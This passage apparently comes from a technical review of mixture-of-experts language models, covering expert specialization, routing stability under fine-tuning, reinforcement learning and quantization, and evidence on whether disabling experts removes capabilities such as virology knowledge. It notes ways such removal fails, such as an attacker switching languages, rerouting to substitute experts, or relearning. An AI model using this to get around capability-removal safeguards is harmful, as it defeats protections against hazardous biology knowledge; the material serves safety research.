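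Lasy and colleagues also scored the method of Herbst and colleagues under harder conditions. The original test used equal numbers of activating and other passages, so answering "yes" every time would get an F1 score of 0.67. With only 15% activating passages, always answering "yes" scores 0.26, while Herbst's method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Their own descriptions, built from many features, scored 0.49 and 0.60 respectively. The passages in which an expert is most active apparently show only part of what it responds to.

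Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialization inside the experts. In six models, they scored neuron j of expert i for a domain D by

$$I_{ij}(D) = \lVert v_{ij} \rVert \sqrt{\sum_{x \in D} \bigl(w_i(x)\, a_{ij}(x)\bigr)^2}$$

Here w_i(x) is the router's weight for the expert, a_ij(x) is how strongly the neuron responds to token x, and v_ij is the vector it adds to the output. The researchers kept the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for samples of chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share 6.25%.

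Many of these neurons are concentrated in a minority of experts: depending on the model, a domain is overrepresented in 13% to 23% of the experts, which contain 66% to 83% of the neurons selected for that domain alone. The router also uses these experts more for that domain than for others. Their combined share of the traffic is 26 percentage points higher in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only 3.7 points higher in the older Qwen1.5-MoE. Part of this link between neurons and routing is automatic, because the score includes the router's weight. When the researchers corrected for how often the router picks each expert, the median correlation fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, but it remained positive in every model.

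### How far the results conflict

| Study | Unit | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Group of experts | Average weight, mostly at the last token of a question | Nine subjects share most of their top experts |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | Set of experts used by a text | Selection frequency over whole texts | Similar vectors reach similar experts; subject is a poor guide to single texts |
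| Herbst and colleagues | Expert | Passages with the largest weighted output | An expert performs a narrow task |
| Lasy and colleagues | Expert | Features that predict selection | An expert responds to many unrelated things |
| Zhou and colleagues | Neuron | Weighted contribution over whole texts | Domains use different neurons, concentrated in mixed experts |

Most of these results are compatible. A token's vector reflects grammar, format and style as well as subject, and the router responds to all of them. At the end of a multiple-choice question, format dominates, so the subjects look alike. Over whole documents, differences in subject become visible, and they are clearer among neurons than among experts because several domains can use one expert in different ways. This would also explain why "Mixtral of Experts" found so little difference between scientific papers when it compared them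 by counting how often each expert was used.

Herbst et al. and Lasy et al. disagree about whether one description can cover an expert. The evidence from Lasy et al. matters more for removal, because deleting an expert removes everything it does, including whatever never appears in the passages that activate it most.

### Expert count, shared experts and load balancing

With more experts, each one should be able to specialize more narrowly. Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons matched single concepts most cleanly in the models that use the smallest fraction of their experts per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 6%, did better than Mixtral, which uses 25%. *MoE Lens* (2026) cites Monet, a model with far more experts, in which individual experts cover classes such as chemical compounds and diseases.

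Ordinary models are far from that. The autoencoders that Lasy and colleagues used for gpt-oss-20b distinguish 131,072 features, and each layer of the model has 32 experts. If every feature belonged to exactly one expert, each expert would cover about 4,000 features on average. With Kimi K3's 896 experts per layer, each would cover about 146.

Lasy and colleagues also argue that combining unrelated subjects in one expert has an advantage. Features that rarely occur together can share neurons without interfering, so a model loses less by putting herbs and C++ into one expert than by putting two branches of virology there. If this is right, successful training alone will not make experts specialize in broad subjects.

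There is little evidence that shared experts free the routed ones to specialize. The overlap between domains was about the same in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has shared experts, as in the two models without them, though this is a weak test because the models differ in many other ways. A common expert can also form without being designed in. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* found one alongside weakly specialized experts, and *MoE Lens* reports that predictions depend mainly on a few experts even where there is some domain specialization.

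Besides evening out traffic, load balancing can work against specialization by training the router to ignore what the tokens in a batch have in common. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write each token's vector as μ + ξ, where μ is the part shared across the batch and ξ is the part specific to that token. A large μ pushes all the tokens toward the same experts, which a balancing loss penalizes. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the loss is near its minimum only if μ raises every expert's score by roughly the same amount. Adding the same number to every score changes neither which experts are chosen nor their weights, so the router in effect ignores μ.

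Ignoring μ does little harm when a batch mixes many subjects, because μ then contains only what most text has in common. If the developer balances the load over a small batch from one source, μ also includes the subject, and the router learns to ignore that too. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this is why Qiu and colleagues' 2025 models used the same experts for every topic when they balanced the load over small batches. Two models that balance the load without an extra loss showed no sign of ignoring μ.

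However, removing the balancing loss is not enough to produce experts with clear subjects. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes small models in which routing was diffuse with or without that loss. Tasks matched experts clearly only after the researchers added a training objective for that purpose.

### Looking for the experts behind virology

Comparing virology papers with general web text would probably find experts that specialize in scientific prose, citations and Latin names. It is better to compare them with other biology papers in the same format, so that the main difference is subject. The researcher should choose the experts using one set of documents and confirm their specialization on another, as Zhou and colleagues do with neurons.

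The search also has to cover more than one kind of text. Zhou and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions and free text in the same category shared only 35% of their top neurons, while two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. A map made only from WMDP's multiple-choice questions could therefore miss much of what the model uses to write a laboratory protocol. Reading and writing can also activate different experts, so the researcher should record routing while the model writes its answers as well as while it reads the prompt.

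An expert's preference for virology tokens, even when well controlled, shows only where the router sends those tokens. Earlier layers may already have supplied the relevant fact before a token reaches the expert, which may only help convert it into output text. Shared experts can also hold virology knowledge, but a search by lift cannot detect it because they process every token, so their lift is always 1. Attention layers have no router, so routing records do not cover them.

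Experts that the router does not choose may also encode knowledge of the subject. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* points out that training evaluates only the route a token takes, so it doesn't measure whether another expert would have done better. Retraining only the last layer's router changed two models' performance on competition mathematics, even though the experts stayed the same. Experts that the original router did not choose evidently had some useful ability. If the same is true of virology, blocking the preferred experts could leave part of the capability in place.

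The search can also miss an expert that stores facts about viruses, if the router picks that expert as often for many other subjects as for virology.

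## How stable routing is

An expert map lists which experts process a subject's tokens. A researcher makes it with one version of a model, on certain texts and under certain serving conditions. If any of these changes, the router may send the subject's tokens to other experts, and an operator who relies on the old map will then disable or monitor the wrong ones.

### Measuring overlap

Take the sets of experts A and B that a layer picks for the same token before and after some change. The usual measure of their overlap is the one that Wang, Xu and colleagues applied to pairs of domains, known as Jaccard similarity:

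$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of 8 that share 6 experts contain 10 different experts between them, so their overlap is 6/10, or 0.6. Some researchers divide by the set size, k, instead, which gives 6/8, or 0.75, for the same pair. Two random sets of k experts out of N share k²/N experts on average, which is one expert when a layer uses 8 of 64.

Neither measure takes the router's weights into account. Suppose the eight experts have weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.05. If a change replaces the last two, the remaining six held 90% of the original weight, but if it replaces the first two, the remaining six held only 50%. The overlap is 0.6 in both cases, but replacing the first two is a real change of path, while replacing the last two may only reflect a near-tie, in which a tiny shift in scores swaps the experts just above and below the cutoff.

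### During pretraining

Muennighoff and colleagues compared OLMoE's routing at four points in pretraining with its routing at the end. After 1% of pretraining, the router selected up to about 60% of the eight experts that the final model selects for the same token. After 40%, it selected up to about 80% of them. Chance would give 12.5%. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer was by far the slowest. The expert with the highest score settled more slowly than the set of eight, so an expert's weight is less predictable than whether it is selected.

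The researchers describe this as early saturation, which is accurate for training but less reassuring for mapping what each expert does. At least a fifth of the routing choices 40% of the way through pretraining still differed from the final ones, which corresponds to an overlap of no more than about 0.67. A developer who located the virology experts at that point would have to locate them again when pretraining ended.

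Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, found that routing looked almost fixed from the start. They tracked two word fragments, "ed" and "an", through several checkpoints. Each fragment's preferred experts barely changed, even after the developers cut code from about half of the training data to a fifth or less and switched to a different training objective. The researchers suspect that an expert handles an unfamiliar token badly, which raises the loss and pushes the router back to the token's usual expert. However, they compared averages over all occurrences of a fragment, and single occurrences could have moved between experts without changing the average. The OLMoE comparison is stricter because it follows each token separately.

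Developers can also fix the routes deliberately. StableMoE, a 2022 design, learned the routes in a first stage and then froze the router for the rest of training.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A finished model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from example answers, and then through training on preferences or rewards. Any of these can cause an expert selection shift, a change in which experts the same input reaches. (Unlearning can cause one too, as a later section describes.)

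In OLMoE, the first two kinds of training left the distribution of traffic across experts about the same, which Muennighoff and colleagues attribute to routes settling early. Xue and colleagues likewise saw little change in how unevenly OpenMoE loaded its experts after fine-tuning on conversations. Both results concern only the total traffic to each expert. If virology moved from expert 5 to expert 9 and patent law moved the other way, those totals could stay the same even though the map of topics to experts would be wrong.

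Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training reinforces the ones that score well, has a larger measured effect. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a single weight update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, roughly 10% of the experts activated for the same response were different. The model uses 8 experts in each of its 48 layers, so this is about 38 of the 384 choices it makes for each token. A training run can include hundreds of updates. If each update replaced 10% of the remaining original choices and none returned, only 35% would remain after ten updates. The true figure is probably higher, since experts near the cutoff can drop out and return, but a map of the experts made before reinforcement learning is a poor guide to the trained model.

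These shifts also disrupt training, because the algorithm compares how probable a response is before and after an update, and different experts may have computed the two probabilities. One remedy is routing replay. The developer records which experts the model used earlier and forces it to use them again during the update. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two versions. One replays the routes that the training software computed for the older weights, and the other replays the routes recorded when the model generated the response. *PR2* (2026) instead tries to predict the updated routes.

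With replay, the router's assignment of tokens to experts can still change during training. In the version that Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, the recorded routes determine which experts run, but the current router still computes their weights and continues to learn. Zheng, Liu and colleagues stopped using replay after switching to an algorithm that compares the probabilities of whole responses, which fluctuate less than those of single tokens.

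Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, object that replay withholds training from experts the current router would have picked. They let the router choose freely and discard the 8% of responses whose routing has changed most. Their score for a response is

$$D = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{2} \sum_{e} \left| u_l(e) - u'_l(e) \right|$$

where L is the number of MoE layers, and u_l(e) and u′_l(e) are the shares of layer l's selections that go to expert e before and after the change. A score of 0 means the same overall use of experts, and 1 means no expert in common. An auditor could use the score to compare two versions of a model, although it misses swaps that cancel out, as when one token moves from A to B and another from B to A.

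The same researchers show why testing a model's answers cannot replace this comparison. If two experts produce the same output for a token and receive the same weight, swapping them leaves every probability in the answer unchanged. An update can therefore invalidate the map and still pass every behavioral test.

### Numerical noise and quantization

Routes can differ even when the weights are identical. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in serving software, then ran the same text through training software. The router chose a different set of experts in about 10% of its decisions, counting one decision per token per layer. For 94% of tokens, the set differed in at least one layer.

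This 10% counts every set in which at least one expert differs, so it is a much smaller change than the one from reinforcement learning. If one expert in eight differs in each of those sets, about 1.3% of the selected experts have changed.

Small errors have this effect because near-ties are common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, a 2026 study of compression, measured the gap in router scores between the last expert selected and the first one left out in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The median gap was between 0.047 and 0.078, and 62% to 79% of routing decisions had a gap below 0.1. At a gap of 0.1, the selected expert's routing probability is only 1.1 times the other's.

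Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, introduces larger errors. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with their quantized versions on about 120,000 token positions.

| Model | Experts used per token and layer | Replaced at 8 bits | Replaced at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
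| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

When OLMoE is quantized to 4 bits, about one expert changes in every two sets it selects. Nearly all of these swaps are between the experts ranked eighth and ninth, and the top few ranks hardly ever change. Forcing the full-precision model to follow the 4-bit version's routes produced only 2.7% of the quality loss that quantization causes. The eighth and ninth experts apparently serve much the same function for a given token. This makes a map more tolerant of noise, but it also suggests that the model may already have a substitute for an expert that is removed.

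That result comes from one model and one measure of quality. *EAC-MoE* (2025) reports that changed routes considerably worsened the predictions of Mixtral-8x7B and an early DeepSeek model under 3-bit quantization, and that restoring the original routes helped. Coarser rounding probably explains part of the difference. Mixtral also uses only two experts per token, so one swap replaces half of them. In the compression study, holding the routes fixed prevented 7% to 15% of the changes in the predicted next token at 4 bits, and 48% to 66% at 8 bits, where the weight errors are much smaller.

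Sakthivel and colleagues also quantized everything in OLMoE except the routers. The routing change fell by only a fifth, so most of it came from changes to the token vectors that reach the routers. Fine-tuning should also be able to change the routes even if a developer freezes the routers, because training the other layers changes the vectors the routers receive.

### Batching, capacity limits and fewer active experts

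Servers process many users' requests together in a batch. Ma and colleagues explain that batch size can determine which low-level program performs a calculation, and so the order in which numbers are added. A request's routing can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server. Sakthivel and colleagues got identical routes when they repeated a run at fixed precision, so an auditor who needs to reproduce a routing record exactly should keep both the weights and the serving conditions fixed.

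Some models also limit how many tokens an expert can process, and a full expert skips any later tokens the router assigns to it. Xue and colleagues found that OpenMoE skipped few tokens in ordinary pretraining text but a large share of the later tokens in conversations and multilingual text. Fine-tuning on conversations did not fix this. A routing record for such a model needs to show which tokens each expert processed, because the router's choices include tokens that were skipped. OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE do not skip tokens this way.

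An operator can also save computation by using fewer experts than the model was trained with, which may weaken the model's refusals (see the next section). Going from 8 experts to 4 limits the overlap to 4/8, or 0.5, even if the ranking stays the same. An expert that usually ranks between fifth and eighth for virology would disappear from most records. The ranking will also change in later layers, because they receive different inputs.

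### Context, wording and language

Even on the same server, a model can route the same subject to different experts. Xue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-MoE, like OpenMoE, routes a token much the same way whatever the context, but that Mixtral does not. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, tested the effect of context more directly with 1,000 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, with the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models to define the word in context and compared the experts that processed it.

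In all three models, the overlap was lower when the meanings differed. The gap was widest in the middle layers and grew with model size. So these models would tend to route "culture" in a microbiology paper and "culture" in an art review to somewhat different experts. DeepSeek-R1 also has far more experts than Mixtral, and this may explain its wider gap just as well as its size does.

A request's wording can affect routing more than its subject. *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching* (2026) compared requests written from a single template in each category. Requests about equipment and parts had an overlap of 0.229. Among pairs whose generated answers had almost no text in common, the overlap fell to 0.092, barely above the 0.078 between different categories. For requests about diagnosing faults in a process, it fell from 0.291 to 0.158, so subject still had some effect. The test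 used only 16 requests per category, but it suggests that a rephrased request may not activate the experts on a map made from a single template.

Changing the language can have an even larger effect. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses most for each language with those it uses for English.

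| Overlap with English | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Thai | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

An overlap of 0.43 between two sets of eight experts means they share about five, and 0.05 means they share fewer than one. A map made from English text would therefore miss most of the experts the model uses for the same task in Bengali or Swahili, especially in the late layers.

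Major languages share more experts. *RA-MoE* (2026) identified the experts that DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat uses for mathematics problems in English, Chinese and Spanish. Every pair of languages had an overlap of at least 0.41, against 0.07 for random sets. The comparison used only problems the model had solved in all three languages, which may favor similar routes. An auditor who can watch only some layers would probably do best with the middle ones, where languages overlap most and differences in meaning are clearest.

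### Separate training runs

A map of one model's experts can't be applied directly to another model trained from scratch, even with the same design and data. Expert numbers are arbitrary. Swapping experts 5 and 17, along with their entries in the router, changes only their labels. Random starting weights determine which expert gains an early lead, which the router then reinforces.

The second run might still develop similar experts that are numbered differently. Muennighoff et al. and Xue et al. each tracked routing within a training run, so their results don't show whether this happens. A researcher could test it by running the same text through both models and pairing the experts that process the most similar sets of tokens. If the two models spread subjects over different combinations of experts, no renumbering will make the maps agree.

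### When to remake a map

Retraining a model from scratch or changing the number of active experts requires a new map. So does reinforcement learning, unless a comparison shows that the old map still holds. After lighter fine-tuning or quantization, it makes sense to check the old map first. The operator can do this by running a fixed collection of virology papers and comparable biology papers, in several languages and formats, through each new version.

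The operator needs a baseline for the overlap with the old routes, and can get one by running the old version twice under different serving conditions. If those two runs overlap by 0.97 and the new version overlaps with the old one by 0.96, little has changed beyond the usual noise. If the new version's overlap is instead 0.89, about what Sakthivel and colleagues found for OLMoE at 4 bits, the operator should check whether the swapped experts were nearly tied at the cutoff or had high weights. The operator should also measure overlap separately on the virology papers, because an average over general text would hide a large change in such a small subject.

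Overlap alone can't show whether the map still works, because an expert may keep its virology tokens but start to receive many others, so that its activation no longer indicates virology. The operator therefore also has to recompute each mapped expert's lift on the new version, and remake the map if the experts no longer distinguish virology from the rest of biology.

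## Switching off experts in an ordinary model

The most direct form of removal is to block the experts that the model uses most for the unwanted subject and leave the rest of the model alone. An operator with an up-to-date expert map can try this without any training, but it works only if the remaining experts cannot do the same job. Most of the evidence on whether they can comes from expert pruning, in which developers delete experts so that a model fits into less memory.

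### The procedure

The operator runs two collections of text through the model, one on the target subject and one general, and computes a score for every expert in every layer:

$$d_i = u_i(\text{target}) - u_i(\text{general})$$

Here u_i is how much the layer uses expert i on that text. The operator blocks the experts with the highest scores before the layer picks its top k, then measures the target ability and general abilities. As a control, the operator repeats the measurement after blocking randomly chosen experts instead.

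Ranking experts by the difference between their shares of virology and general tokens can give a different order than ranking them by lift, the ratio of those shares. Suppose expert A processes 40% of virology tokens and 30% of general tokens, while expert B processes 6% and 1%. A ranks first by difference (10 points against 5), but B ranks first by lift (6 against 1.3). Blocking A reroutes many virology tokens, but also 30% of general tokens. Blocking B does little harm to other text, but it misses the 94% of virology tokens that B never processed.

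How the operator measures an expert's use matters even more. *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) ranked the 256 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1 on 25 sample problems per subject and kept the top half. The full model averaged 67.2 on eight tests. The pruned model averaged 31.6 when experts were ranked by how often the router picked them, 56.5 when ranked by total router weight, and 66.6 when ranked by the paper's own score, EASY-EP. That score multiplies the router's weight by the length of the expert's output vector and counts a token more if the experts change it a lot. A removal plan based on selection counts would therefore probably miss many of the experts that matter. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) found that rankings based on routing and rankings based on output length agreed on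 only 56% to 64% of the experts to keep in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with the 50% expected from two random halves.

The sample text can be small, but it needs to resemble the use the operator wants to block. With five coding problems, Dong and colleagues found over 90% of the experts they would have found with many more. But when they ranked experts on pretraining text about mathematics instead of the model's own solutions, the pruned model scored 29.3 instead of 79.2 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A ranking made only from virology papers could likewise pick the wrong experts.

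There is no standard number of experts to block, so an operator can block a few more at a time and measure how the target and general scores fall. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) skips roughly the first and last six layers, which mostly handle the surface of the language and the form of the output. Dong and colleagues also found that different subjects share more of their top experts in the lower layers.

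The operator can test a plan by masking experts and delete them later. Jha points out that masking and deletion give identical outputs if the router rescales the chosen experts' weights to add up to 1. Some routers, including OLMoE's and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's, don't rescale them. In these models, deleting experts together with their router entries multiplies the remaining experts' weights by 1/(1 − P), where P is the probability that the router gave to the deleted experts. This is why B's weight rose from 0.30 to 0.59 in the earlier four-expert example when the operator blocked A before the softmax.

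Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) found in *What We Keep of What We Forget* that this inflation lowers average accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the model and the share of experts deleted. An operator who overlooks the inflation may take the lost accuracy as a sign that the deleted experts held the knowledge. Deleting an expert's parameters but keeping its router entry avoids the problem, because the other experts then keep the routing weights they had in training.

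### Pruning has the opposite aim

Pruning deletes the experts that a task depends on least, and it succeeds if the remaining experts can still do the task. Capability removal has the opposite goal, so it deletes the experts that a subject depends on most and succeeds only if the remaining experts cannot replace them.

Pruning works well by its own standard. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on the same models. REAP ranks each expert by its average weighted output length over the tokens that reach it. OptEP, the paper's own method, looks for the set of experts that together best reproduce the layer's original output. An optional second step adjusts the remaining experts' weights to bring the layer closer to that output.

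| Model | Experts deleted | Test | Full model | Random | REAP | OptEP | OptEP with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 96.4 | 0.0 | 76.1 | 83.5 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62.5% | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 60.6 | 0.0 | 38.4 | 48.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 75% | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 97.6 | 0.7 | 84.1 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 97.9 | 1.4 | 75.9 | 80.5 | 86.9 |
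| Mixtral-8x7B | 50% | Mathematics (GSM8K) | 47.6 | 3.1 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 28.2 |

A high score after pruning has two possible explanations. The deleted experts may have contributed nothing to mathematics, in which case mathematics is concentrated in a minority of experts and removal looks more feasible. Or they may have contributed and the remaining experts compensated for their loss, in which case the same might happen when a removal plan deletes experts. The random column favors the first explanation for the newer models, because the remaining experts could not compensate for the loss of randomly chosen ones. But deleting three quarters of the experts at random breaks the whole model, so this result is weak evidence about what happens when an operator blocks a few dozen.

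Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, describe the substitution exactly. Let T be the experts that the router originally picks for a token, P the deleted experts, and R the next-ranked experts that fill the empty places. The main part of the change in the layer's output is

$$\Delta = \sum_{j \in P \cap T} w_j E_j(x) - \sum_{i \in R} w'_i E_i(x)$$

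where w and w′ are the weights before and after the deletion. A second part, from rescaling the weights of the experts that stay, is usually small. The researchers prove that

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 \le (1+\rho)^2 \Bigl( \sum_{j \in P \cap T} w_j \lVert E_j(x) \rVert \Bigr)^2$$

where ρ is the ratio of the longest to the shortest expert output in the layer.

The effect of deleting several experts is not the sum of their individual effects, because of the square. If two deleted experts each contribute an output of length 1, the squared terms sum to 2 when the outputs go to different tokens, but the term is (1 + 1)² = 4 when they go to the same token. The researchers' method, HOPE, records how strongly each pair of experts contributes together and avoids deleting both members of a strong pair. With half the experts deleted, its average rank among five methods was 1.58, against 2.42 for REAP,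 and it beat REAP by up to 6.1 points on a test of long coding tasks. Ranking experts one at a time to plan a capability removal will also give wrong estimates for such pairs.

The inequality also explains why deleting the experts with the highest pruning scores is not a reliable way to remove a capability. A small right-hand side guarantees a small change in the output, which is all that pruning needs, but a large one does not guarantee a large change. Even if the deleted experts contribute a lot, the replacements in R may produce almost the same output.

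An operator can replace a deleted expert with a constant output, so that the next-ranked expert doesn't take its place. MoNE, one of the methods Ali and colleagues compare, uses the deleted expert's average output whenever the router picks that expert. A constant cannot supply a fact about a particular virus, so this approach looks better suited to removal than rerouting does. However, Ali and colleagues tested it only for pruning, and other experts and later layers could still compensate for the deleted expert.

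Further training can also let the rest of the model take over from deleted experts. Adjusting the surviving experts' weights more than doubled the pruned Mixtral's score in the table. Jha recovered about half of the performance lost to heavy pruning with a short fine-tune that left the surviving experts frozen, so the recovery must have come from changes to other parts of the model. Both methods used the original model as a teacher, which an attacker may not have. Even so, these results make it doubtful that deleting experts would withstand a relearning test.

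### Keeping one subject and testing the others

Some pruning studies come closer to capability removal because they prune a model for one subject and then test it on another. Dong and colleagues kept the half of DeepSeek-R1's experts that scored highest on one subject, then measured how well the model still performed on other subjects.

| Experts kept | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Medicine | Finance |
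|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Top half for mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Top half for coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 53.0 |
| Top half for science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 57.5 |

Pruning a model to preserve one subject mainly damages the others, but they keep much of their performance. The model pruned to preserve mathematics keeps 73% of its coding score, even though it lost half its experts and nobody tried to protect coding. Related subjects survive best. The model pruned to preserve science keeps 82% of its score in medicine, which suggests that it may be hard to delete virology and keep the rest of biology.

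Jha's results show the same pattern. Jha used a sample that was 70% code to choose which half of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's experts to delete. The pruned model solved 89.6% of the problems in one coding test, compared with 89.0% before, but lost 4.5 points on another. Its perplexity on general chat (roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between) rose from 5.2 to 12.0. Jha warns that perplexity can mislead, since one pruned model predicted code better than the original but scored 58 points lower on coding problems.

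Routing can make a model's abilities look more separate than they are. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares the top 128 of 256 experts for code with the top 128 for Wikipedia text. The two lists together cover 198 experts, so they share 58, slightly fewer than the 64 expected by chance. On code, the code list receives 81.3% of the router's weight and the Wikipedia list receives 38.0%. But these shares were measured with every expert available. If the code list were deleted, the router would send code to the remaining experts.

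All of these models give up most subjects to keep one. A developer who wants to remove virology has the reverse task and can afford to delete far fewer experts. (Ai2 reports that its EMO model does nearly as well as the full model on a given task with only 12.5% of its experts, but EMO's developers trained it for this.)

### Deleting the experts that a subject uses

Dong and colleagues also tested removal by deleting the experts that ranked in the top 128 for one subject but not for the other two. Without its science experts, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70.9% to 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Deleting the mathematics experts lowered its AIME score from 77.1 to 67.3, and deleting the coding experts lowered its coding score from 63.3 to 55.7. In each case, scores in the other two subjects changed by less than 2.3 points, and some rose.

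So the deletions were selective, but they removed little. Deleting the science experts removed 26% of the model's above-chance accuracy on GPQA, and the other two deletions removed about an eighth of the score. The model remained strong in every subject the researchers tried to remove. The subjects were also broad and quite different from one another, and the researchers did no relearning test.

The experts that a subject depends on most are often ones that other subjects need too. When Dong and colleagues picked experts with EASY-EP instead of router weight, deleting the coding experts lowered the coding score by only 1 point. They suspect that the three lists of experts overlapped more under EASY-EP, leaving fewer experts unique to each subject. Jha ranked experts by the ratio of their contribution on code to their contribution on general text. The more this ratio counted in choosing experts,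 the worse the pruned models were at coding. Lift has the same weakness as a guide to removal, because it favors experts specific to a subject over those important to it.

Switching off smaller units may work better. Zhou and colleagues found that zeroing a domain's most important neurons, which are spread over many mixed experts, caused large losses on that domain's tasks. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 262,144 tiny experts per layer and reports removing knowledge of a domain without degrading general performance. But Monet is not an ordinary model, and its largest version scores only about 38% on MMLU, so it has little knowledge to lose. Each of its experts combines one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves. An operator can disable a single expert, but deleting its weights would damage every other expert that shares a half with it.

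Bandarkar and colleagues ran the most careful test on single facts. They asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B trivia and prehistory questions in 12 to 42 languages and kept those that a model answered correctly in only some languages. For each question, they looked for experts with higher router weights in the languages where the model answered correctly. They subtracted each expert's average weight for the language and excluded experts that ranked near the top for many questions. They then used a statistical test and a minimum difference in weight to narrow the list to at most 25 experts per question, disabled those experts, and asked the question again in every language.

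| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts in the model | 5,760 | 6,144 |
| Experts disabled per question (average) | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Correct answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Lost with another question's experts disabled | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Lost with random experts disabled | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Questions wrong in every language afterwards | 69 of 381 | 38 of 325 |

This is good evidence that a few experts can matter a great deal for one fact, but weaker evidence that disabling them removes it. GLM-4.5-Air still answered 82% of the questions correctly in at least one language, so an attacker could often get the fact by switching languages. Disabling the experts was also much less effective where a model had originally answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, and a model that is dangerously good at virology would presumably know the basic facts in most major languages.

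Disabling experts turned 3% to 4% of the wrong answers into right ones, more than repeated runs alone would explain. Bandarkar and colleagues infer that a model can reach a fact by another route when its usual one is blocked. They also caution that the experts they found, though important for retrieving a fact, may not store it.

Their control with swapped questions suggests that different facts about prehistory depend on different small groups of experts. In GLM-4.5-Air, disabling the experts for one prehistory question removed 47.5% of the correct answers to that question. Disabling the experts for a different prehistory question removed only 8.0%, compared with 4.8% for random experts. At 20 experts per fact, covering the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio would take about 25,000 selections from 5,760 experts, which would leave few experts untouched unless the groups overlapped heavily. Some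 experts may also serve prehistory as a whole, but the researchers' filter would have excluded them.

No published study appears to have disabled experts in an unmodified model to remove hazardous knowledge and measured the result on WMDP, either before or after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues delete experts for this purpose, but only after training has moved the knowledge into them. For ordinary models, the evidence for removing capabilities by switching off experts therefore comes from tests with mathematics, code, science and trivia, where much of the ability usually survived.

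### Side effects

A few experts are so important that the whole model breaks without them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) calls them super experts and finds that they persist across stages of training. They produce extremely large values in the token vectors, and later layers rely on those values. Counting how often each expert is selected can miss them. Ali and colleagues found that a single super expert explains why pruning by count fails on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

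Super experts can distort a removal experiment in two ways. If the operator's list includes one, WMDP accuracy will fall along with accuracy on everything else. The random control can also include one. A random tenth of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts has a 10% chance of containing its super expert, and a single such draw can make removing the chosen experts look harmless by comparison. The operator should first find the super experts, by deleting experts one at a time or looking for the extreme values, and exclude them from both lists.

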